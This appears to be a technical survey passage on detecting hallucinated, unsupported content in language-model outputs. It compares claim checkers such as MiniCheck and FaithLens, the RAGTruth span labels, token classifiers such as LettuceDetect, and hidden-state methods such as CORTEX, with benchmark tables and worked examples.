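1. GPT-3.5 breaks a claim written by a person into separate facts, such as "The Forth Bridge will reopen to trains on Monday morning."
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination: "The Forth Bridge will be closed to trains on Sunday" and "Every railway line that closes on Sunday will reopen on Monday morning."
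3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences in its own words. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document that leaves out one sentence of a pair. If a check confirms that the remaining material doesn't fill the gap, this document no longer supports the claim.

The same claim therefore appears with two very similar documents and opposite labels, so the model can't learn to mark claims as supported just because their words occur in the source. The recipe also merges the facts into shorter claims, some of which the document still supports without the missing sentence. A companion procedure starts from real documents, deletes one sentence at a time from a passage, and relabels the facts in a summary of that passage.

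Together, the two procedures produced only 14,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 difficult pairs from ANLI and fine-tuned Flan-T5, a model with 770 million parameters, to create MiniCheck. MiniCheck scored 74.7% on their benchmark, compared with 61.4% for the same model trained on ANLI alone, so the synthetic data made a large difference.

The LLM-AggreFact benchmark pools ten datasets in which people judged whether documents supported claims. The datasets cover news summaries, summaries of interviews and meetings, answers from chatbots and search engines, and Wikipedia sentences with their citations. The benchmark's score is balanced accuracy averaged across the datasets. The costs below are for the whole test set of about 13,000 claims.

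| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | $107 |
| MiniCheck | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1% | $165 |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9% | $0.85 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5% | $1.87 |
| SummaC-Conv | 62.1% | $0.85 |

MiniCheck was nearly as accurate as GPT-4 at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. The two SummaC versions ranked in the opposite order to the one Laban and colleagues found. Laban and colleagues tuned a separate threshold for each dataset, whereas Tang and colleagues always used the midpoint of each metric's range, as someone without labelled data would have to.

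Larger models have since overtaken MiniCheck, though not by much. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports the benchmark's public leaderboard as of 15 November 2026. The best published system, nimble-v4-max, averaged 79.5%. It has 27 billion parameters and answers a question with a probability instead of generating text. By then the benchmark included an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, on which current systems do well. On the original ten, nimble-v4-max averages 78.4%, less than four points above MiniCheck's 2024 result. About two-fifths of the gain comes from the Wikipedia sentences, where accuracy rose from 72% to 87%. MiniCheck still scores higher on CNN/DailyMail summaries, with 69.9% against 67.6%.

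The five best systems score within one point of each other, so their ranking means little. Hobbs and Hinson sell a checker that combines three models and scores 79.51%, with a 95% confidence interval about two points wide. Label errors probably also lower the scores. On ExpertQA, a dataset of answers to specialists' questions, the leading systems all score about 60%, and MiniCheck scored 59% in 2024.

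### Verdicts that come with a reason

MiniCheck returns only a score. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write an explanation along with its verdict. They started with existing training examples and had a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for each. Three filters then reduced 52,000 examples to 28,000:

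- The larger model's verdict had to match the known label.
- The explanation had to make the correct label more probable to the model that was about to be trained.
- The example had to help that model with at least half of a varied set of other examples.

After training on the filtered data, FaithLens went through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and learns from rewards. It earned one reward for a correct verdict and another if its explanation led Llama 3.1 8B, a model not trained for this task, to the correct verdict.

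Si and colleagues tested FaithLens on LLM-AggreFact and HoVer, a dataset whose claims require several steps of reasoning. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 for supported claims and the F1 for unsupported ones. FaithLens scored 86.4, GPT-5.2 scored 86.1, and a later, 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck scored 80.7. The lead over MiniCheck is substantial, but 0.3 points is too little to rank FaithLens above GPT-5.2. Checking a sample of 1,200 claims cost $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

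These scores can't be compared with the leaderboard's 79.5% because both the statistic and the data differ. Si and colleagues used a cleaned version of the benchmarks, made by researchers who had found 9.1% of the original examples ambiguous and another 6.6% mislabelled.

The evidence for the explanations is weaker than the evidence for the verdicts. GPT-4.1 rated the explanations 90.4 out of 100 on average for readability, helpfulness and informativeness. In a comparison on 120 examples, people found them more informative than GPT-4o's in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%. But GPT-4.1 rated only explanations of correct verdicts, and a fluent argument for a wrong verdict is most likely to mislead an editor. An explanation could also earn the reward by merely stating the right answer, since that could be enough to steer the untrained model to it.

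*ThinknCheck* (2026) and *InFi-Check* (2026) present similar small checkers. *ThinknCheck* trains a model to write brief reasoning before it answers yes or no. *InFi-Check* builds training claims linked to the source sentences that support them, with a separate altered version for each type of error.

Different checkers can give the same text very different scores. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) scored one set of summaries of multiple news articles with four checkers. The average score was 54 from FactCC, 73 from AlignScore, 83 from MiniCheck and 95 from FaithLens. A statement that a system's summaries are "95% faithful" therefore means little without the name of the checker. A specialised checker also isn't always the best choice. In *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026), a prompted GPT-5-mini was better at finding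 unsupported sentences than either MiniCheck or AlignScore.

### Splitting sentences into claims

A sentence can contain several facts, and a checker may accept them all because the source supports one. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) repeatedly found this pattern among its misclassified claims, where a compound statement had not been fully split. Many systems therefore break the output into atomic claims and reject a sentence if any of its claims is unsupported. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines an atomic claim as a fact that can't be divided further. Each claim should also preserve the original meaning, be worth checking and make sense out of context.

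The size of an atomic claim depends on how sentences are split. Tang and colleagues typically got two to four claims per sentence, while the procedure in *Averaging Bias* produced nearly five.

Splitting clearly helps to locate an error, but its effect on accuracy is small and inconsistent. Tang and colleagues ran several checkers on LLM-AggreFact with and without it:

| Checker | Whole claim | Split | Change |
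|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9% | 69.1% | +1.2 |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | 71.5% | +1.1 |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | 75.6% | +0.3 |
| MiniCheck | 74.7% | 73.3% | −1.4 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5% | 64.6% | −1.9 |
| SummaC-Conv | 62.1% | 58.8% | −3.3 |

They advise against splitting for accuracy alone, because it takes two to four times as much computation. When Si and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten checkers, mostly newer ones, the changes in accuracy ranged from −0.2 to +0.5 points.

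One reason for the small gains is that requiring every claim to pass makes false alarms more likely, just as scoring a summary by its lowest-scoring word does. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting text into claims improved results when each claim had its own evidence and the verdicts were reliable. When the evidence was coarse or the verdicts were noisy, splitting made no difference or made results worse. According to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), the effect also varies with input length and the checker's strength.

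Dividing a long summary into sentences may be more useful than dividing its sentences into claims. LLM-AggreFact treats each CNN/DailyMail summary as a single claim, though most have several sentences. Hobbs and Hinson's system detected 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its component models, which checked each summary whole, detected 21. Of the 15 summaries that only the full system judged correctly, eight depended on checking one sentence at a time. But on a sample, another component, a large general-purpose model, reached a balanced accuracy of 75% without any splitting, compared with 77% for the full system. The full system also accepted fewer of the supported claims among the Wikipedia sentences, 71% compared with 88% for the component that detected 21 unsupported summaries.

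The splitter may add information the text never stated or leave out a false claim, as *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) points out. With current language models, such mistakes seem uncommon. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims by hand and found that one misrepresented the original text and 13 were unclear out of context. They also found three omissions. *VetScore* (2026) found problems in 11 of 120 passages from answers to veterinary questions, most of them minor. Correcting them changed the average score by less than 0.01.

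Making claims understandable on their own can also introduce errors. "It will cost £2 million" is useless without knowing what "it" is, but a splitter that fills in the wrong noun creates an error that wasn't in the output. *TriQua* (2026) compared splitting methods and found that the one whose claims stood alone most often also produced more claims that the original text didn't entail. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite claims to stand alone, which altered between 11% and 57% of them, depending on the dataset, but didn't make any of the checkers more accurate.

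Splitting a sentence into separate claims can hide errors. "The Forth Bridge will close on Sunday because buses will replace the trains" reverses cause and effect. Splitting it might leave "The Forth Bridge will close on Sunday" and "Buses will replace the trains", both of which the article supports. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees a split won't lose information in this way. It also notes that a claim can follow from the evidence and still mislead, because readers infer more than its literal meaning. For example, a summary that reports the bridge's closure but omits that trains return on Monday would pass every test in this section.

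## Training a word-level classifier on errors marked by people

Claim checkers such as MiniCheck judge whole sentences or claims, whereas an editor needs to know which words are wrong. CTC's classifier could identify individual unsupported words, but it was trained on artificial errors because people had marked so few real ones. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected real errors on a much larger scale. They gave 2,965 inputs to six language models and paid annotators to mark the unsupported spans in all 17,790 outputs.

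| Task | Outputs | Outputs with an error | Marked spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question from three web passages | 5,934 | 29.1% | 2,927 |
| Describing a business from its database record | 6,198 | 68.6% | 9,290 |
| Summarising a news article | 5,658 | 29.8% | 2,072 |

The businesses are restaurants and nightlife venues. Each record has fields such as parking and Wi-Fi, and up to three customer reviews.

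Kovács and Recski reproduce one label from an answer to a question about quartiles. According to the retrieved passage, the third quartile splits the "lowest 75% (or highest 25%)" of the data. The model wrote that it splits the "highest 75%". The annotator marked only those two words, classed them as an "evident conflict" and noted the original wording. The same output also wrongly describes the median as the middle value of the lower half, but the label they reproduce doesn't cover this error.

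The annotators chose among four types of error. A conflict contradicts the source, like an intrinsic error, and "baseless information" has no support there, like an extrinsic one. Either can be evident or subtle:

- Evident conflict: most of the injured reached Kathmandu by road, but the output has them airlifted.
- Subtle conflict: a reviewer complains that a restaurant is always crowded, and the output places it "in a crowded area".
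- Evident baseless information: the record lists takeaway, and the output adds delivery.
- Subtle baseless information: the onions in a recipe become "cooked onions".

The boundary between evident and subtle errors is blurry. For example, an invented happy hour "from 4 pm to 7 pm" counts as subtle, though it is as specific as any other made-up fact.

Niu and colleagues count unsupported additions as errors even when they are true, but they tag those that may be true so that other researchers can exclude them. These make up 13.5% of the marked spans. Their rule for blank database fields is more unusual. If the Wi-Fi field is blank and the output says there is no Wi-Fi, the annotators marked an error, because blank means unknown. This rule accounts for 209 of the 354 spans marked in GPT-4's business descriptions.

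Two annotators labelled each output independently. They agreed on 91.8% of outputs and 78.8% of spans, and a third person reviewed the cases where they differed considerably.

### Using a detector to choose between two answers

Niu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 13 billion parameters, to read a source and an output and write out the hallucinated spans. To test whether this detector could improve what a user sees, they used it to choose between the outputs of two models with similar error rates for each of 450 test inputs. The table shows the share of chosen outputs that contained an error according to the human labels.

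| Pair of models | Random choice | Fewer flagged spans | No flagged spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B | 52.4% | 41.1% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 9.8% | 5.6% | 4.8% |

Choosing the output with fewer flagged spans cut the error rate by about a fifth for the weaker pair and by more than two-fifths for the stronger one. The strict rule, which accepts only outputs with no flagged spans, had a lower error rate (19.3% versus 41.1%), but it found an acceptable output for only 328 of the 450 inputs. Both rules choose an output with no flags for those 328, so the difference comes almost entirely from leaving out the other 122 inputs.

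The same arithmetic implies that nearly all the outputs chosen for those 122 inputs contained errors, so the detector was very good at recognising inputs on which both models had failed. It was less reliable when it found no error, since about one in five of the outputs it passed still contained one. Niu and colleagues suggest generating more candidates when both models fail. A system could also decline to answer.

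### How LettuceDetect works

A model with 13 billion parameters is expensive to run on every output. Kovács and Recski trained much smaller classifiers on the same human labels and released them as LettuceDetect. The method has five steps:

1. Join the source, the question and the output into one sequence, with markers between them.
2. Run the sequence through ModernBERT, a 2024 successor to BERT, which gives each token a vector that depends on the text before and after it.
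3. Pass the vector of each output token through a classification layer, which returns the probability that the token is hallucinated.
4. During training, compare these probabilities with the human labels, which are 1 inside a marked span and 0 elsewhere.
5. When checking a new output, join neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 into spans.

The training loss covers only the output's tokens, because those in the source and the question have no labels. For an output with $N$ tokens, labels $y_n$ and predicted probabilities $p_n$, it is the usual cross-entropy:

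$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[\,y_n \log p_n + (1-y_n)\log(1-p_n)\,\big]$$

The word "highest" in the quartile example has the label 1. If the model gives that label a probability of 0.9, the word adds 0.11 to the sum, whereas a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this sum. The source tokens still matter because the model needs them to detect that "highest" is wrong.

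Suppose the trained model scores "highest" at 0.91, "75" at 0.84 and "%" at 0.77, and every other token below 0.3. These three adjacent tokens then form one span, "highest 75%". If "75" scored 0.45 instead, the program would report two spans, "highest" and "%".

LettuceDetect also accepts inputs of up to 4,096 tokens, compared with 512 for Zhou and colleagues' detector. The longest RAGTruth example has 2,632 tokens.

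The design is close to CTC's token classifier, since one minus the hallucination probability is in effect an alignment score. The main difference is the training data. CTC's artificial errors mostly added content from outside the source. The model that wrote "highest 75%" instead wrongly combined two phrases from the passage, a mistake that CTC's method of generating errors would rarely produce.

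The human labels also show which rewordings people accept. They follow conventions, such as the rule about blank fields, that no classifier could learn from randomly altered sentences.

### Deciding whether an output contains an error

The table gives F1 in percent for deciding whether an output contains any error, on the 2,700 outputs in RAGTruth's test set.

| Detector | Parameters | Questions | Businesses | News summaries | All |
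|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 440 million | 51.3 | 75.9 | 52.5 | 65.4 |
| LettuceDetect, base | 150 million | 65.5 | 87.9 | 50.5 | 76.1 |
| LettuceDetect, large | 396 million | 70.2 | 88.5 | 59.7 | 79.2 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned | 13 billion | 68.2 | 88.1 | 59.1 | 78.7 |
| RAG-HAT | 8 billion | 74.8 | 91.6 | 67.6 | 83.9 |

The larger LettuceDetect matches a Llama model more than 30 times its size. It processes 30 to 60 examples per second on a single GPU, so it could check all of RAGTruth in ten minutes or less.

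The overall scores are inflated because more than half of the corpus's faulty outputs are business descriptions. Errors are so common in these descriptions that flagging all of them would give an F1 of about 81%, if the test set had the same share of errors as the whole corpus. For news summaries, F1 is likely to be closer to 60% than to 79%.

Luna scores low partly because of its training data. In *Luna*, Belyi, Friel and colleagues (2024) trained it only on question answering, in five fields such as finance and customer support, and had GPT-4 Turbo write the labels. The other four detectors were trained on RAGTruth itself, so their training data had the same tasks and annotation rules as the test. GPT-4 Turbo also labelled whole sentences. If one word was unsupported, every token in its sentence was labelled "unsupported", which is poor training for finding the unsupported word.

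Luna's way of handling long sources is more interesting. It starts from an NLI model and works best with 512 tokens at a time, so the program cuts the source into windows and checks the whole output against each one. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that window $i$ supports output token $j$, the output's score is

$$\text{support} = \min_{j}\ \max_{i}\ p_{ij}$$

Luna needs only one window to support each token, and it scores the whole output by its least supported token. In the paper's example, an output says that Washington, D.C. is the capital of the US and was founded in 1791. One window supports the first fact and another supports the second. Luna accepts this output, but a checker that compared the whole output with each window separately would reject it every time.

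Luna performed about 68% as well on legal contracts longer than 16,000 tokens as on short ones, compared with 56% for a version that evaluated whole outputs. Luna still can't confirm a token that depends on evidence from two windows.

*RAG-HAT* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has the best scores in the table. Song and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 to judge one sentence at a time, given the source and the full output. Its sentence-level F1 is 73.6%. It doesn't mark spans, but a second model describes what is wrong with a rejected sentence. When a single model wrote the description before giving its verdict, F1 fell to 65.8%. Song and colleagues suspect that the many words of the description diluted the training signal from the verdict.

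They also used the detector to train another model to hallucinate less. GPT-4 Turbo rewrote that model's faulty answers, guided by the detector's descriptions, and the model was trained to prefer the rewritten versions. People found errors in 34.4% of its answers before this training and 25.7% after. The detector's count fell further, from 36.9% to 22.7%. FaithDial's critic was too generous in much the same way. Here, the model had been trained on rewritten answers that the detector had already accepted.

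(Kovács and Recski credit RAG-HAT's detection scores to this preference training, but the detector itself had only ordinary fine-tuning.)

### Finding the wrong words

LettuceDetect's scores are much lower when it has to locate the errors. The table shows F1 in percent, based on how many characters the predicted and human-marked spans share.

| Detector | Questions | Businesses | News summaries | All |
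|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, fine-tuned | 58.2 | 53.5 | 38.8 | 52.7 |
| LettuceDetect, base | 61.5 | 57.4 | 36.7 | 55.4 |
| LettuceDetect, large | 64.4 | 60.0 | 44.6 | 58.9 |

The detector flags an output as faulty if any token scores above 0.5, so it can flag a faulty output correctly even when it picks the wrong token. Locating the errors is harder because the detector has to find all of them and get their boundaries right. If it marks "the highest 75% of the data" where the annotator marked "highest 75%", an editor would be satisfied, but only 11 of the 27 marked characters match the label, so the F1 is 0.58.

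Errors are also rare at the token level. According to *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), error spans in RAGTruth have a median length of 5 tokens and a mean of 9.4, and they make up about 5% of all tokens. The chance that an error begins right after a supported token is 0.6%, but once an error has begun, the chance that it continues to the next token is 90%. The difficult part is therefore recognising where an error starts.

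The annotators also found errors harder to locate, as their lower agreement on spans shows. This disagreement limits the score any detector can reach. Two later, larger detectors did no better than LettuceDetect's 58.9%. One from the same group, with 2 billion parameters, reached 57.4%. The comparison in *SOPO* (2026) gives 58.3% for a 14-billion-parameter model trained with rewards for overlap with the human-marked spans.

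News summaries are the weakest task for LettuceDetect. The large model finds only 35.5% of the hallucinated characters in them, with a precision of 60.2%. Poor boundaries aren't the main problem, because the model gives no flag at all to 44% of the faulty summaries. The other two detectors in the table miss even more, with recalls of 30.8% and 28.1%, so the cause probably isn't specific to one model. Several explanations are plausible, though none of these papers tests them separately:

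- Summaries supply only 14% of the marked spans in the corpus, while business descriptions supply 65%.
- The business descriptions come from the same few fields each time, so their errors repeat. Blank fields alone account for about 18% of them. A mistake about one news story has little in common with a mistake about another.
- The news articles are longer. Those from CNN/DailyMail average 648 words, compared with 243 for the passages behind the questions, so the relevant sentence is harder to find.

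Lowering the 0.5 threshold would raise recall but also cause more false alarms. That may be a good trade-off for an editor who will check every flag anyway.

### Missing labels and old models

Some of the detector's apparent mistakes are errors that the annotators missed. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, report that a second annotation of 408 question-answering and summary outputs raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. The tenfold increase suggests a stricter standard as well as more careful reading. Yu and colleagues then rechecked nearly the whole test set themselves and found about 1.7 times as many faulty outputs as the original labels show.

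On these new labels, LettuceDetect had 91% precision and 55% recall for whole outputs, compared with 80% and 78% for the large model on the original labels. Many of its apparent false alarms were therefore correct, but it missed far more outputs with errors than the original labels indicated. It may have learned to miss the same kinds of errors as the annotators who labelled its training data.

The recheck also has limitations, because a language model chose which outputs to review and the reviewers were developing a competing detector. Still, when the reviewers sampled 70 of the outputs that the model had not selected, more than 98% of the labels were right.

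The labels also mark incorrect words in the output without linking them to the input, as *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) points out. LettuceDetect can therefore highlight "highest 75%" but can't show the reader which line of the passage contradicts it.

A more basic problem is that all six models date from 2023, and the weakest ones made most of the mistakes. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together produced only 7% of the marked spans, including 140 in the news summaries. Most of the errors available for training a detector therefore come from Llama 2 and the first Mistral 7B. Current models probably make fewer and subtler errors, and Niu and colleagues found that detectors were worse at catching subtle ones. In *SHAM-Bench*, LettuceDetect scores much lower on several other datasets than on RAGTruth.

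New human labels are expensive, and they become more expensive as models improve because errors are rarer. If one output in ten contains an error, annotators have to read about ten outputs to find one example. Recent projects have therefore returned to automatic labels. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, four language models mark the errors in each training example, and a weighted average of their marks becomes the token labels. The resulting detector, TokenHD, looks for mistakes in mathematical reasoning, so its results don't show how well the approach would detect content that a source doesn't support.

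LettuceDetect's developers have gone back to manufactured errors. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) start with correct answers about program code, web pages and research papers. A language model then proposes one or two small changes that make an answer wrong, and a program applies them and records their exact position. Unlike BART in CTC's method, the language model reads the source first, so it can write convincing contradictions.

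This produced 74,285 examples, about half of them with errors. The 2-billion-parameter detector mentioned above was trained on these examples, RAGTruth and another dataset. It raised the F1 for flagging RAGTruth outputs from 79.2% to 81.8%, though its larger size may explain some of the gain. It scored 81.7% at locating the mistakes inserted in the Wikipedia examples, but only 57.4% at locating those that people had marked in RAGTruth.

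## Comparing a model's internal states with and without the source

LettuceDetect learned from human labels to identify words that the source doesn't support. Another approach examines a language model's internal states as it processes the output. Adding the source to the input should change how the model processes a word that the source supports, and the change should be weaker or of a different kind for an unsupported word.

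A hidden state is the vector a model computes for a token at one of its layers. Attention weights set how much each of the other tokens contributes to that vector. A program can read both from any model whose weights are public, but closed commercial models don't expose them.

### Tracing summary words back to the article

Marfurt and Henderson (2022), in *Unsupervised Token-level Hallucination Detection from Summary Generation By-products*, used the attention weights that BART produces anyway while it writes a summary. One set of these, the cross-attention, connects each summary token to the tokens of the article. When BART copies a phrase, the weights form a diagonal, with the first copied token linked to the first token of the phrase in the article, the second to the second, and so on. The method uses this pattern to sort the summary's words:

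1. It aligns a summary token with an identical article token if that article token has one of the four highest weights. The single highest weight often falls on the marker that opens the article, so using it alone would miss many matches.
2. It fills gaps by letting the three tokens on each side vote on where a token should align, assuming that the diagonal continues.
3. It treats aligned tokens as possible intrinsic errors, because they come from the article but the summary may combine them wrongly. Unaligned tokens are possible extrinsic errors.

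For aligned words, the method measured how strongly BART's attention connected the matching phrases within the article. In one summary, Mike Tyson "lived in a gaudy, abandoned mansion", but the article was describing the mansion's present state. The method correctly gave "gaudy, abandoned" the weakest connection to the rest of the sentence. But over whole datasets, this score did barely better than flagging every word, and Marfurt and Henderson dropped it.

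Two other scores worked better. One is the share of a sentence's words that align with the article, which detects sentences on an unrelated subject. The other is BART's uncertainty about which word to write next. This uncertainty tends to be high only at the first word of an invented phrase, so the method applies the first word's score to the whole phrase.

Marfurt and Henderson tested the BART method on 150 CNN/DailyMail summary sentences they had picked as likely to contain errors. About 14% of the words were unsupported. Average precision was 0.35, compared with 0.33 for the detector of Zhou and colleagues, even though the BART method needs no labels and no second model. But average precision for intrinsic errors alone was only 0.05, partly because the sorting put only 57% of them among the aligned words. More fundamentally, knowing where a word came from doesn't show whether the summary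 uses it correctly.

Later methods use related signals in newer models. *Lookback Lens* (2024) compares the model's attention to the source with its attention to its own earlier words. *LRP4RAG* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2024) traces each answer token's score backwards through the layers to find which source tokens contributed to it, but uses the result only to judge whole answers.

### Taking the source away

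A more direct test is to remove the source and see what changes. The simplest version uses probabilities. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, has a language model score the same text with and without the source, takes the difference in log-probability for each token, and averages it over each sentence. Low averages are suspicious. These invented numbers for the bridge story show the idea:

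| Word | Probability with the source | Probability without it | Difference in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sunday" (supported) | 0.60 | 0.10 | +1.8 |
| "Saturday" (contradicted) | 0.02 | 0.20 | −2.3 |
| "1890" (not in the source) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Unsupported additions and contradictions both score lower than the supported word. Bouke's results fit this: a version with a small trained classifier had an AUROC of 0.77 for sentences with unsupported additions and 0.78 for those with clear contradictions, which BART's attention could hardly detect.

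The method used no training labels and reached an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75 on RAGTruth sentences, depending on which of six models did the scoring. None of the six had written the answers. Perplexity with the source present reached 0.60 to 0.67, so the comparison adds useful information. MiniCheck, which was given the whole source, scored higher, at 0.83.

The method's main weakness is that a model may be able to generate supported content without the source. If the news item had given the bridge's opening date, "1890" would be supported, but the difference might still be close to 0 because the model learned the date in training. On RAGBench, a dataset with many short factual answers, the AUROC fell to 0.60. Removing the source also shortens the input and changes the position of every later token, which can change probabilities for reasons unrelated to support.

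### Comparing hidden states

Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, make the same comparison with hidden states, which carry far more information than a single probability. The method has six steps:

1. Build two inputs, one with the question, the source and the answer, and one with only the question and the answer.
2. Run an open model on both. It generates nothing, because the answer already exists.
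3. For each answer token, take the final-layer hidden state with the source and subtract the one without it.
4. From this difference, subtract the differences of the earlier answer tokens, each weighted by the attention that connects it to the current token.
5. Pass the results of steps 3 and 4 to a small neural network, which returns a suspicion score between 0 and 1. It learns from answers with labelled tokens.
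6. Smooth the scores so that neighbouring tokens tend to agree.

If $h_i$ is the hidden state of answer token $i$ and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight between it and an earlier answer token $j$, steps 3 and 4 compute

$$\Delta_i = h_i^{\text{with}} - h_i^{\text{without}} \qquad\qquad c_i = \Delta_i - \sum_{j<i} a_{ij}\,\Delta_j$$

The difference $\Delta_i$ is a vector, so the classifier can use its direction as well as its size. This should help it detect contradictions. If the source has "Sunday" but the generated text has "Saturday", the source may strongly affect how the model processes "Saturday", and the wrong day would look well supported if the classifier used only the size.

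Step 4 deals with words that the source supports through an earlier part of the answer. One example is the answer "Buses will replace the trains. The buses will run on Sunday." The news item supports the second "buses", but the model has already processed the first one, even in the input without the source. Adding the source therefore makes little difference at the second "buses", so that word could look invented.

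A toy example with single numbers instead of vectors shows how the subtraction helps. Suppose the source changes the first "Buses" by 1.0 and the second by 0.2, and the attention weight between them is 0.7. The residual $c$ for the second mention is 0.2 − 0.7 × 1.0 = −0.5. If the answer had invented ferries, the source might change both mentions by only 0.2, giving the second a residual of 0.2 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.06. The second mentions of buses and ferries have the same $\Delta$ but different residuals, so the classifier can tell them apart.

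The residual doesn't always distinguish invented words from supported ones. In "The buses will be free", the invented word "free" might also change by 0.2 and have a strong attention link to "buses", which would give it the same residual of −0.5 as a supported word. The classifier would then have to rely on details of the full vectors that the toy version leaves out.

### Smoothing neighbouring scores

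Human annotators mark errors as spans, but a classifier that scores tokens separately can leave gaps that split one error into two. CORTEX's last step repairs such gaps.

The smoothing considers every way to label the tokens as hallucinated or supported, and gives each labelling a weight, which is a product of factors. A token with raw score $s$ contributes a factor of $s$ if it is labelled hallucinated and $1-s$ if not. Each pair of neighbouring tokens contributes a factor of $p$, the persistence, if their labels match and $1-p$ if they differ. A token's smoothed score is the total weight of the labellings that mark it as hallucinated, divided by the total weight of all labellings.

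Suppose the three tokens "highest", "75" and "%" have raw scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8, and the persistence is 0.9. For the middle token, the weights are

$$\text{hallucinated: } 0.4 \times (0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1)^2 = 0.219$$

$$\text{supported: } 0.6 \times (0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9)^2 = 0.041$$

The smoothed score is 0.219 / (0.219 + 0.041), or about 0.84. The gap disappears, and the program reports one span.

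The same step can make a detector miss a one-word error. If "Saturday" is the wrong day and scores 0.8, while its neighbours score 0.2 each, the weights are 0.8 × 0.26² = 0.054 for hallucinated and 0.2 × 0.74² = 0.110 for supported. The score for "Saturday" falls to 0.33, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would no longer flag it.

CORTEX uses a much higher persistence for tokens, 0.993. An isolated error requires two label changes, one at each end, which together reduce its weight by a factor of about 20,000. In an otherwise clearly supported passage, a single wrong token would need a raw score above 0.9999 to stay above 0.5. Average precision doesn't fully reflect this reduction because it depends only on how the tokens rank, and a lowered score may still be higher than most others.

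A persistence of 0.993 suits supported text better than errors, because runs of identical labels would average about 143 tokens, far longer than the error spans in RAGTruth. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* uses separate rates, 0.994 for supported tokens and 0.90 for hallucinated ones, which would cut the penalty for a one-token error from about 20,000 to about 1,700. The 0.90 rate also implies that roughly one hallucinated span in ten is a single token.

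Smoothing can also merge separate errors. In one example from Furumai and colleagues, it joined several hallucinated fragments into one long span that included supported words between them.

A detector can instead learn how labels follow one another. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion* computes 33 features for each token, such as whether the word occurs in the source and how predictable it is. A classifier that scored each token separately reached an AUROC of 0.73 on RAGTruth, while a recurrent network that read the features of the whole output reached 0.84. A larger network that scored tokens separately reached only 0.77, so most of the gain seems to come from using the surrounding tokens.

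### Results for tokens and whole answers

Furumai and colleagues tested CORTEX on the question-answering part of RAGTruth and on HalluRAG, running the answers through three open models. With Qwen3-8B on RAGTruth, CORTEX had a token-level average precision of 0.59, compared with 0.46 for the next best method, RAGLens. A method based only on each token's probability scored 0.05, about the same as guessing.

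They then added the components one at a time. The difference between hidden states with and without the source scored 0.47 on its own, about the same as RAGLens. Adding the residual raised the score to 0.53, and adding smoothing raised it to 0.59, so the larger gains came from the residual and smoothing.

Smoothing works with any token scores, so the fairest comparison applies it to competing methods too. Furumai and colleagues smoothed the scores of RAGLens, which picks out hallucination-related features from the model's internal states, and SAPLMA, which trains a classifier directly on hidden states. The table shows average precision before and after smoothing.

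| Data and open model | SAPLMA | RAGLens | CORTEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 → 0.49 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.52 → 0.57 |
| RAGTruth, Qwen3 8B | 0.42 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.51 | 0.53 → 0.59 |
| RAGTruth, Mistral 7B | 0.40 → 0.50 | 0.42 → 0.53 | 0.49 → 0.55 |
| HalluRAG, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.57 → 0.71 | 0.73 → 0.77 |
| HalluRAG, Qwen3 8B | 0.66 → 0.71 | 0.64 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.75 |
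| HalluRAG, Mistral 7B | 0.62 → 0.71 | 0.56 → 0.74 | 0.69 → 0.73 |

CORTEX has the best raw scores throughout. After smoothing, it still leads the next best method on RAGTruth by 0.02 to 0.09, which is a narrower lead than before with Llama and Mistral but a slightly wider one with Qwen3. On HalluRAG, RAGLens has higher smoothed scores than CORTEX with two of the three models. The other methods may also be at a disadvantage, because they were designed to judge whole answers and Furumai and colleagues had to adapt them to tokens.

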